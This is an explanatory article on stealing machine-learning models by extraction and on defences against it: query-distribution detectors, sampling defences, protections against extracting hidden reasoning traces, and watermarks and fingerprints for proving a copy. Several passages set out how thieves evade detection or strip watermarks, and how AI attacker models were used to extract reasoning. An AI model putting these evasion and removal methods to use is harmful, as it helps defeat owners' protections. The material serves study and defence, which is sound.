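A small language model turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy between the incoming batch $X$ and an honest batch $Y$:

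$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \bar k(X,X) + \bar k(Y,Y) - 2\,\bar k(X,Y)$$

Here $\bar k$ is the average similarity between pairs of queries, taken within a batch or across the two. If queries in the incoming batch have an average similarity of 0.6 to one another, honest queries 0.5, and pairs across the batches 0.4, the discrepancy is 0.6 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.3. Two batches of the same kind would have a discrepancy close to zero. The detector averages the discrepancy over 20 honest batches and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold by comparing honest batches with one another, so it needs no examples of attacks.

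The team tested it on 14 combinations of attack queries and honest queries. They also adapted older detectors to text, including PRADA, which flags unusual distances between queries. The columns on the right show the share of batches each method caught when the thief had sent 5%, 10%, 25% or all of the queries.

| Detector | False alarms | 5% | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
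| Distance of each query from typical honest ones | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

A thief who sends a small share of a batch is hard to detect because the expected discrepancy is proportional to the square of that share. At 5%, the discrepancy is 1/400 of what it would be if the thief had sent the whole batch.

On a large service, the thief's share of traffic could be far below 5%. Even at 5%, if one batch in 1,000 contained the thief's queries, the detector would raise about five false alarms for every real one. An alarm about mixed traffic also doesn't identify the accounts responsible. The service could check each account separately, but the campaign Anthropic described averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, less than half a batch. OpenAI's suspicious users averaged four prompts each over the two busiest days. A provider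 would first have to identify related accounts, for example from shared payment details.

The attack queries in these tests were also fairly distinctive. Many came from Wikipedia text or fixed templates, as in Krishna and colleagues' work, while the honest queries were film reviews, news or ordinary questions. A competitor who sends realistic programming tasks would be harder to distinguish from an honest programmer.

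### Changing how the text is sampled

The US agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected thieves. Antidistillation sampling, a method from 2025, alters every answer. It changes the victim model's token probabilities before sampling so that a model trained on the resulting text performs worse.

Javaheri and colleagues tested it at three strengths, which lowered the victim's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. Few customers would accept even the 10% loss. At every strength, the copy was worse than one trained on unaltered text. After reinforcement learning, the copies from the two weaker settings performed almost as well as the one trained on unaltered text. The strongest setting did lasting damage, but mainly because the victim's answers had become very bad.

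*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a method that leaves the probabilities unchanged but controls the random numbers used to draw from them. Ordinarily, every answer uses fresh random numbers. Under this method, the service calculates them from a secret key, the topic of the query and the number of times the account has asked about that topic. An account never gets the same numbers twice for the same topic, so its answers are as varied as before. But every account gets the same numbers for, say, its third query about a given topic.

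Suppose a thief uses 50 accounts and sends the same prompt 20 times from each. The thief would normally get 1,000 independent answers, but with the defence every account receives the same 20. Diao and colleagues express this as a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between a copy's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. When $K$ accounts each send $T$ queries, the bound normally shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{KT}$. In the simplest version of the defence, where all accounts get the same answers, it shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so with 50 accounts the bound is about seven times as large as it would be without the defence.

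The team also tested the method with a large Qwen model as the victim. Copies based on three smaller open models became less accurate at mathematics and programming, while the quality of answers to individual users stayed the same.

The protection depends on how much the accounts' queries overlap. Different prompts still get different answers, even when the random numbers match, and a thief with many prompts has less reason to repeat them. The method also assumes that other controls limit how much a single account can collect. Javaheri and colleagues' experiments covered only the 2025 method, so it is unknown whether reinforcement learning would also undo the damage from repetitive data.

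### Protecting hidden reasoning

OpenAI's defences of November 2026 try to stop customers from obtaining full reasoning traces. According to 日本時事新聞, the company trains its models to refuse requests for hidden reasoning. Separate classifiers check incoming requests for extraction attempts and outgoing text for leaked reasoning, including text a model sends to external tools. The system also ties each trace to the conversation that produced it and discards later reasoning if someone edits earlier messages.

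OpenAI tested the protections using six AI models as attackers. The attackers had only the information available to an outside customer and could adapt their approach to the victim's replies. The table gives their average success rate.

| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, with its original protections | GPT-6.2 Astra, with the new protections |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
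| Reasoning about the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

At these rates, a thief would need 270 times as many attempts to collect the same number of traces about earlier questions, and about 25 times as many for current questions. Each attempt costs money and gives the provider another chance to notice the theft. OpenAI says it now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

The two columns differ in both the model and the protections, so they don't show how much each protection contributed. OpenAI ran the test itself, and human attackers with more time might find approaches that the six models missed. The test also counts only stolen traces, but a thief can still collect final answers and summaries, which were enough in Javaheri and colleagues' experiments.

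These protections also affect honest developers. Many programs shorten or rewrite earlier messages to save tokens. With the new models, this can discard the reasoning, so the model has to think again, which takes longer, costs more and can lower the quality of the answer. OpenAI has not published how often its protections block legitimate requests. Anthropic introduced similar classifiers in October and puts its own rate below 0.1%. It says the classifiers cut the amount of reasoning extracted through its service by 90% to 99%, or more.

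A provider can also refuse to answer requests in a narrow field. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declines some cybersecurity requests, and Javaheri and colleagues cite a report by the company that these refusals stopped a competitor's attempt to copy the model's cybersecurity skills. Refusal leaves the thief nothing to reconstruct, but it also denies answers to honest security researchers. Refusing requests for mathematics or ordinary programming would take away what most customers pay for.

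## Telling a stolen copy from an independent model

The owner of a model may suspect that a rival service runs a copy of it. Similar accuracy does not prove copying, so the owner needs evidence that an independent network would almost never produce. The owner can train a secret mark, called a watermark, into the model in advance, or look afterwards for a fingerprint, which is a behaviour peculiar to the victim model that nobody put there deliberately.

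### How much of the decision boundary a copy keeps

Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs by a single feature, and the victim model switches from "cat" to "dog" at 0.50. Finetuning changes most parameters only slightly, so a finetuned copy might switch at 0.51. Pruning changes the model more, but retraining restores most of the old answers, so a pruned copy might switch at 0.53. An independent network, which started from different random parameters, might switch at 0.60. All four models agree on a typical cat at 0.20 and a typical dog at 0.90. An unusual cat at 0.55 distinguishes the copies from the independent network, because the victim and both copies call it a dog and the independent network calls it a cat.

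An extraction thief starts from random parameters and learns about the boundary only through the victim's answers. If the nearest queries on either side of the boundary were at 0.40 and 0.70 and the service returned only labels, the copy's boundary could fall anywhere between them. More queries would narrow this gap, and fewer would be needed if the service returned probabilities. But a photograph has thousands of dimensions, and no set of queries covers the whole boundary, so the copy only approximates the victim's boundary, more closely in some places than in others.

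### Watermarks in the parameters and in the answers

A parameter watermark is a string of bits encoded in a model's weights. In a common scheme, the owner keeps a secret list of multipliers for each bit. To read a bit, the owner multiplies the weights by its multipliers and adds up the results. The bit is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 if it is negative. For the weights (0.9, −0.3, 0.4), the multipliers (1, 1, −1) give 0.2, so the first bit is 1, and (−1, 1, 1) give −0.8, so the second is 0. During training, an extra term in the loss pushes the sums towards the signs that encode the owner's message. The owner needs the suspect model's parameters to read the message.

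An owner who can only query the suspect model needs a trigger watermark. Chen and colleagues added an apple logo to the corner of 500 pictures of automobiles, labelled them "cat" and mixed them into the training data. The resulting network classified every new automobile with the logo as a cat, while independent networks almost never did.

Both marks cost some accuracy. The CIFAR-10 victim scored 84.8% without a mark, 83.8% with a 128-bit parameter watermark and 82.9% with the trigger.

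In *Copy, Right?*, the parameter watermark survived pruning but the trigger watermark did not. The parameter watermark identified the pruned copies about as well as DeepJudge's internal measurements did. The trigger watermark failed after the thief pruned 20% of the weights or finetuned all layers without pruning. The paper seems to contradict itself because one passage, about the trigger watermark, reports that pruning completely removed the mark, while a later one, about the parameter watermark, says the experiments showed watermarks to be robust against finetuning and pruning.

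This difference is plausible. Each bit depends on the sign of a sum over many weights. Small changes to the weights rarely reverse that sign, and magnitude pruning keeps the large weights that contribute most to the sum. The response to the logo, by contrast, is learned behavior, and finetuning on clean pictures does not reinforce it.

Neither watermark survived extraction. The extracted copy has none of the victim's parameters, so it doesn't contain the message written in them. The victim labeled 100% of the trigger pictures "cat", but each of the three extracted copies gave that label to less than 1% of them. The trigger pictures show automobiles with an apple logo, and the thief never sends such pictures to the victim, so the transfer set has no examples that would teach the copy to label them "cat".

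### Watermarks built to survive extraction

A trigger survives extraction only if the copy learns it along with the task. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepTracer* that triggers with a foreign element activate largely different neurons from ordinary pictures, so a copy can learn the task without the trigger. They instead make triggers from the task's own pictures. They choose four classes that together cover the variety of the dataset, shrink one picture from each and combine the four into a collage. Every collage gets the same secret label, the one an unmarked network is least likely to predict.

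An extra loss term makes the network's outputs for the collages more like its outputs for real pictures with that label. The owner then extracts a practice copy and keeps only the collages that work on both the victim and the copy but fail on an unmarked network.

The table shows how often CIFAR-10 networks gave the secret label to the trigger inputs. The thief received full probability vectors. The oldest method uses abstract art as triggers.

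| Watermark | Victim | Jacobian-based copy | Knockoff copy | Data-free copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract art (2018) | 100% | 10.3% | 43.8% | 18.6% |
| EWE (2021) | 19.4% | 79.8% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| MEA-Defender (2024) | 91.8% | 80.1% | 92.2% | 38.3% |
| DeepTracer | 100% | 82.1% | 98.8% | 100% |

When the thief received only labels, DeepTracer's rates were 77.1%, 74.7% and 97.2%, well above the 20% Yang and colleagues require to call a model stolen. The 97.2% rate matters less because it comes from the data-free copies, which were at most 26% accurate and so too poor to sell.

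The comparison may also be unfair to EWE, a watermark designed to survive extraction, because in this table the mark barely worked even in the victim. *Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that EWE worked 99.9% of the time in a CIFAR-10 victim and 99.7% in an extracted copy. The two teams used different networks, and EWE may need careful tuning.

A watermark that survives extraction must also resist later removal by the thief. Xiao and colleagues tested eight existing removal methods, and none could remove every watermark. Marks that survive extraction share many internal features with the main task, so it is hard to erase one without damaging the other. But these marks have a common weakness. The owner alters ordinary inputs and assigns them an unrelated label, so the decision boundary must run between each ordinary input and its altered version. The team's own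 removal attack, which disturbs the boundary in these places, lowered MEA-Defender's success rate in the victim from 96.5% to 7.6% and reduced accuracy by only half a point.

Their replacement, the class-feature watermark, has no such pairs. The owner collects pictures from several classes unrelated to the task, 250 pictures in one experiment, and trains the network to treat them all as one class. Extra loss terms tie the pictures to the features of the main task and keep the network's outputs for them close together. If a thief later alters the network, it still tends to group the pictures together, even when their label changes. The owner therefore counts the answers that match either the original label or the label to which the group usually moves.

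On CIFAR-10, that count was 100% in the victim, 94% in an extracted copy, 79% after the removal attack and 12% in an unmarked network. The weakest result was 64.7%, after extraction and removal on a 20-class version of CIFAR-100. That is lower than the minimum of 70.15% given in the paper's abstract but far above the 6.7% of an unmarked network. The watermark lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.7 on a set of larger photographs. Xiao and colleagues designed the removal attack before the watermark that resists it, so a thief who studies the new watermark may find a better way to remove it. They did not try their attack on DeepTracer.

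### Fingerprints and DeepJudge's distances

An owner who released a model without a watermark can still look for a fingerprint. IPGuard, an early method, collects inputs very close to the victim's decision boundary and counts how often the suspect gives them the same label as the victim does. When Chen and colleagues tried it with 1,000 inputs, it failed to recognise copies that had all their layers finetuned or 20% of their weights pruned, probably because inputs so near the boundary change label when the boundary moves even slightly.

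DeepJudge combines several measurements, and its test inputs go further past the boundary. The owner selects the photographs that the victim classifies with the most confidence. An algorithm called projected gradient descent then alters each one in ten small steps to make the victim misclassify it, without changing any pixel by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is a set $T$ of adversarial inputs $x'_i$ with true classes $y_i$. The robustness of a network $f$ is the share of them that it still gets right, and the robustness distance is the difference between the victim $f$ and the suspect $\hat f$:

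$$\mathrm{Rob}(f,T) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[f(x'_i) = y_i\big], \qquad \mathrm{RobD} = \big|\mathrm{Rob}(\hat f,T) - \mathrm{Rob}(f,T)\big|$$

Suppose the victim classifies 2 of 100 adversarial inputs correctly, a pruned copy 34 and an independent model 94. The pruned copy's distance from the victim is 0.34 − 0.02 = 0.32, and the independent model's is 0.94 − 0.02 = 0.92. The pruned copy is closer because the inputs were altered to exploit the victim's weaknesses, and the copy retains most of those weaknesses.

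The test's results depend on the size of the alterations. When Chen and colleagues used an attack that makes only the smallest change needed to fool the victim, the distance for copies with all layers finetuned rose from 0.192 to 0.905, just above that attack's threshold of 0.897, so the test missed them. Alterations three times as large as the default also fooled many independent networks and lowered those networks' distance to about 0.57.

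The second measurement uses the whole probability vector. For each adversarial input, let $p$ be the victim's vector, $\hat p$ the suspect's and $q$ the average of the two. The output distance, a form of Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average over all inputs of

$$\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,q)\big]$$

Suppose the victim model gives an altered image of a cat the probabilities (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) for cat, dog and fox. A copy that gives (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) is at a distance of 0.03. An independent network that still classifies the image as a cat, with (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), is at a distance of 0.46. The maximum distance is 0.69, which occurs when the two networks assign all their probability to different classes.

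Both distances need only answers to queries, but four more require access to the suspect's inner layers. Two of these compare single neurons, by the average difference in their outputs and by how often one is active when its counterpart is not. The other two make similar comparisons for a whole layer. All four use different test inputs, which DeepJudge makes for each neuron by altering a real input until the neuron's output passes a limit based on its highest value on the training data. Preparing these inputs took up to 1.2 hours, compared with 3.7 seconds for the adversarial CIFAR-10 pictures, but the owner has to do it only once per victim model.

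### The thresholds and the vote

To decide how small a distance is suspicious, the owner measures independent networks first. DeepJudge calculates a lower bound $LB$ on their distances at 99% confidence and multiplies it by a factor $\alpha$:

$$\tau = \alpha \cdot LB$$

Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.9 for the two distances that need only queries and to 0.6 for the four internal ones. The robustness threshold for CIFAR-10 is 0.816, so the bound before multiplying by $\alpha$ was about 0.907. Under their formula, lowering $\alpha$ lowers the threshold and flags fewer networks, so it should reduce false accusations, though they write that it increases them.

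The published figures are consistent with a bound on the average distance of the independent networks, but a single independent network could easily fall below that bound. The protection against mistaking such a network for a copy comes mainly from $\alpha$, which puts the threshold about four standard deviations below the independent networks' average.

DeepJudge calls the suspect a copy if more than half of the distances are at or below their thresholds. If only two distances are available, both must be. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results.

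| Suspect | Robustness distance | Output distance | Votes for "copy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer finetuned | 0.000 | 0.002 | 2 of 2 |
| All layers finetuned | 0.192 | 0.162 | 2 of 2 |
| Last layer re-initialised, all trained | 0.237 | 0.197 | 2 of 2 |
| 20% pruned | 0.155 | 0.128 | 2 of 2 |
| 60% pruned | 0.318 | 0.233 | 2 of 2 |
| ES Attack | 0.144 | 0.249 | 2 of 2 |
| Knockoff | 0.715 | 0.436 | 2 of 2 |
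| Jacobian-based augmentation | 0.497 | 0.541 | 1 of 2 |
| Independent, same training data | 0.920 | 0.603 | 0 of 2 |
| Independent, other training data | 0.926 | 0.615 | 0 of 2 |
| Threshold | 0.816 | 0.537 | |

The finetuned and pruned copies scored far below both thresholds. They also got both votes on the other three datasets, and all four votes based on internal distances. Even after 60% pruning, the average difference between neurons was about a third of its threshold. The two kinds of independent network scored almost the same, so training on the victim's data did not make an independent network look like a copy.

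Chen and colleagues used only the two query-based distances on extracted copies. An extracted network starts from random parameters, so there is no reason to expect its fifth neuron to compute the same thing as the victim's.

### Why the weakest copy escaped

The Jacobian-based copy got one vote on CIFAR-10 and missed the second by 0.004. It also got one vote on the speech data, but none on the digits. Chen and colleagues consider these misses unimportant because the copies were too inaccurate to threaten the owner's business.

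The one vote the Jacobian-based copy received is also questionable. A network can have a low robustness distance because the alterations that fool the victim also fool it, or because it misclassifies many pictures anyway. This copy was only 40.3% accurate on ordinary photographs, so its distance of 0.497 is weak evidence that it resembles the victim. It did not receive the second vote because its probabilities differed too much from the victim's.

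DeepJudge would call even an untrained network a copy, by two votes to none, if the network gave each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 on every input. Such a network would get about one adversarial input in ten right, for a robustness distance of roughly 0.1. Even if the victim model gave its wrong answers a probability of 1, the output distance would be only 0.53, just below the threshold of 0.537.

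All the independent networks in the experiments were about as accurate as the victim, but an honest competitor might sell a less accurate one. An owner who suspects that a weaker service is a stolen copy should therefore compare it with independent networks of similar accuracy to that service.

### Are better copies easier to detect?

Chen and colleagues argue that a thief who extracts a model faces a dilemma, because a better copy resembles the victim more and is easier to detect. Their figures support this within a single attack. As the Knockoff and ES attacks progressed, the copies became more accurate and both distances from the victim fell.

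The claim fails when we compare different attacks, because the more accurate copy had the larger robustness distance and so was harder to recognise. The Knockoff copy of the CIFAR-10 victim was 74.4% accurate with a distance of 0.715, while the ES copy was 67.1% accurate with a distance of 0.144. The digit copies show the same pattern, with distances of 0.491 for the more accurate Knockoff copy and 0.175 for the ES copy.

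The queries probably explain this. The Knockoff thief sends natural pictures, while the ES thief sends shaped noise and so learns how the victim responds to patterns that mean nothing to people. Adversarial alterations are such patterns, so a copy that has learned these responses shares more of the victim's weaknesses, whether or not it is good at recognising real photographs.

Detection therefore depends on how closely the copy follows the victim's boundary near the test inputs, which is a form of fidelity. An attacker who needs fidelity does face this dilemma, since a perfect functional copy would have a distance of zero. An attacker who only wants accuracy has more freedom, and can get much of that accuracy from a public pretrained network. Chen and colleagues trained all their extracted copies from random parameters, so their results don't show whether DeepJudge would recognise a copy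 that started from a pretrained network.

### Thieves who prepare for the test

A thief who learns which test inputs the owner uses can train the copy to answer them correctly. When Chen and colleagues tried this on a stolen CIFAR-10 network, its robustness distance rose to 0.985, higher than an independent network's, and it was still 81.4% accurate. The owner could detect the copy again by generating new test inputs from other photographs.

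A thief who knows only the type of test can make the copy resistant to adversarial inputs in general. This also defeated both query-based distances, but accuracy fell by about ten points. Detection recovered when the test started from photographs that the victim model classified with low confidence.

Both copies still counted as stolen on the four internal distances, and therefore by a four-to-two majority of all six. An owner who can only query a rival's service can't measure the internal distances, so they have to keep the test inputs secret and replace them once they have been used in a dispute.

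A thief who has the parameters can also weaken the evidence of copying without knowing the owner's test. In *Rethinking Removal Attack and Fingerprinting Defense for Model Intellectual Property Protection*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues made small changes throughout the weights of an image classifier. Accuracy fell by less than one point, but the recognition rates of four fingerprints dropped from 100% to between 39% and 52%. A parameter watermark of the kind that had survived pruning dropped to 69%. The team's own fingerprint stayed at 100%, though they had designed it with this attack in mind.

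### Copies with a different architecture

The internal distances compare matching neurons, so the victim and the suspect must have the same design, at least in the layers being compared. Park, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022) criticise DeepJudge for this requirement in *DEEPTASTER*. Their abstract says that DeepJudge failed to detect any case in which the suspect had a different architecture, but they never ran that test because they considered DeepJudge unable to handle it by design. The thief in that scenario has stolen the training data rather than the model, and DeepJudge isn't meant to detect data theft.

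Park and colleagues tested DeepJudge's four internal distances on other cases. The method identified every finetuned and pruned copy of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, but none of the copies retrained to read handwritten digits, because only two of the four distances fell below their thresholds. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it had identified every copy retrained on house numbers. Park and colleagues used a high learning rate, which may have changed the inner layers more. The method also wrongly flagged one in ten of the independent networks trained on another collection of photographs.

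The two query-based distances don't depend on the architecture, although the suspect must have the same classes as the victim. That makes them the natural choice for extraction, where the thief can pick any architecture. But all the extracted copies in Chen and colleagues' experiments had the victim's architecture, so it is still unclear how well these distances work across architectures.

### Fingerprints in language models

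A language model has no short list of classes to compare, so owners often train it to give a secret reply to a secret prompt. In *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025), the owner instead finetunes the model on 100 ordinary texts, such as news reports, and later checks whether a suspect model has memorized them. *EverTracer* calls this method a fingerprint, although it alters the model's training and so works like a watermark.

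A model that has memorised a text assigns its exact wording a much higher probability than close paraphrases. For example, a suspect model might give a text a log-probability of −40 and slightly reworded versions an average of −60, a drop of 20. Some texts produce a drop in any model because their wording is common, so the owner trains a reference model on 1,000 similar texts and measures the same drop there. If the drop in the reference model is 7, the remaining 13 is the evidence of memorisation. The threshold for this difference allows false alarms on 5% of texts that the suspect model was not trained on.

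The next table shows how much evidence remained after Xu and colleagues pruned LLaMA-2-7B in four ways. It compares EverTracer with IF and HashChain, two methods based on secret prompts and replies. The EverTracer column gives the share of the 100 texts that the test recognised, and the other columns give the share of secret prompts that still worked.

| Pruning method | EverTracer | IF | HashChain |
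|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% | 27% | 0% | 30% |
| Smallest by absolute value, 5% | 13% | 0% | 30% |
| Smallest by squared value, 5% | 16% | 0% | 40% |
| Least effect on the loss, 20% | 72% | 0% | 70% |

EverTracer did best only under the last method, which damages the model least, so a thief would most likely choose it. The low figures still have some value, because an innocent model should trigger about 5 false alarms in 100 texts. If the texts were independent, an innocent model would trigger 13 or more in about one case in 700.

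The methods ranked differently after further finetuning. HashChain's secret prompts stopped working in all four models that Xu and colleagues tested, after finetuning on any of three instruction datasets. EverTracer's results depended on the model and on the texts the owner had chosen. After finetuning on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions, the test detected 96% of one set of texts in LLaMA-2 but only 15% of the same set in Mistral. In LLaMA-3 it detected 96% of that set but only 19% of another, so an owner would do well to plant more than one set.

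EverTracer needs the log-probability of every token in a text that the owner supplies, but many services return only generated text. Xu and colleagues report results for modified copies of the model, not for extracted ones. Extraction would probably remove most of the evidence, because training a copy on the victim's answers about programming would not expose it to the memorised news reports.

### Easy benchmarks

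Fingerprints have no mathematical guarantee on how often they wrongly flag independent models, so they have to be judged by experiment. In *Queries, Representation & Detection*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) found that two common benchmarks were too easy to tell good methods apart from simple ones. They invented a deliberately basic test, which takes inputs that the victim model gets wrong and checks whether the suspect model gives the same wrong answers. In the ten-photograph example from the first section, this test would flag copy B but not copy A.

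An unaltered copy repeats every mistake, so this test always detects it. An independent network that often disagrees with the victim can repeat only some of them. Suppose the victim and the suspect are each right on 85 of 100 inputs and disagree on 25. The suspect is wrong on only 15 inputs, so the victim can be right on at most 15 of the disagreements. The other 10 or more must be among the victim's 15 mistakes, so the suspect repeats at most 5 of those mistakes.

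The table gives the share of stolen models that each method identified with 100 queries, at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of independent models as stolen. ModelDiff compares how the two networks' outputs change between the original and altered versions of each input. SAC measures how similar a network's outputs for many different inputs are to one another, then compares those similarities between the two networks.

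| Method | Pruned copies | Extracted with probabilities | Extracted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 94% | 64% | 12% |
| ModelDiff | 94% | 59% | 14% |
| SAC | 92% | 81% | 59% |
| Shared mistakes | 91% | 78% | 46% |
| Random ordinary inputs | 71% | 46% | 7% |

The basic test came close to the best method or beat more complicated ones. All five methods recognised every unaltered and finetuned copy, so those cases can't be used to rank them. Extraction remains hard to detect, especially when the thief trained on labels alone. In one of the two benchmarks, the stolen and innocent models were unusually easy to tell apart by their mistakes.

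IPGuard's 94% detection rate on pruned copies is hard to reconcile with its failure in Chen and colleagues' tests. The two evaluations used different networks, pruning and criteria for success, so a detection rate from one benchmark is a poor guide to what an owner can expect in a real dispute.

### False accusations

A false alarm rate of 5% is tolerable in a benchmark but not in court, where it would mean accusing one honest developer in twenty. A dishonest accuser could also query an innocent service with odd pictures, write down the labels and present the list as a secret watermark. Xiao and colleagues assume that the owner makes a dated deposit of the watermark inputs and training data with a trusted party before any dispute, which rules out lists written after the fact.

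A date alone does not stop an accuser from preparing false evidence in advance. Adversarial inputs made with one network often fool others too, as Papernot and colleagues showed. An accuser could make such inputs with their own network, deposit them and wait for a competitor's model to make the same errors. The judge would then see matching errors on inputs with a genuine date, although nobody had stolen anything.

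Someone has to run the same inputs on independent networks to expose this. Xiao and colleagues require that networks without the watermark assign the watermark pictures to many different labels. They make no claim when the pictures are too unlike the task's data, because false alarms are more common in that case. DeepJudge also uses independent networks to set its thresholds, but the accuser trains them and could choose ones that make the suspect look like a copy. A neutral examiner should therefore train or select these networks, include some that are no more accurate than the suspect, and generate new test inputs that neither side has seen.
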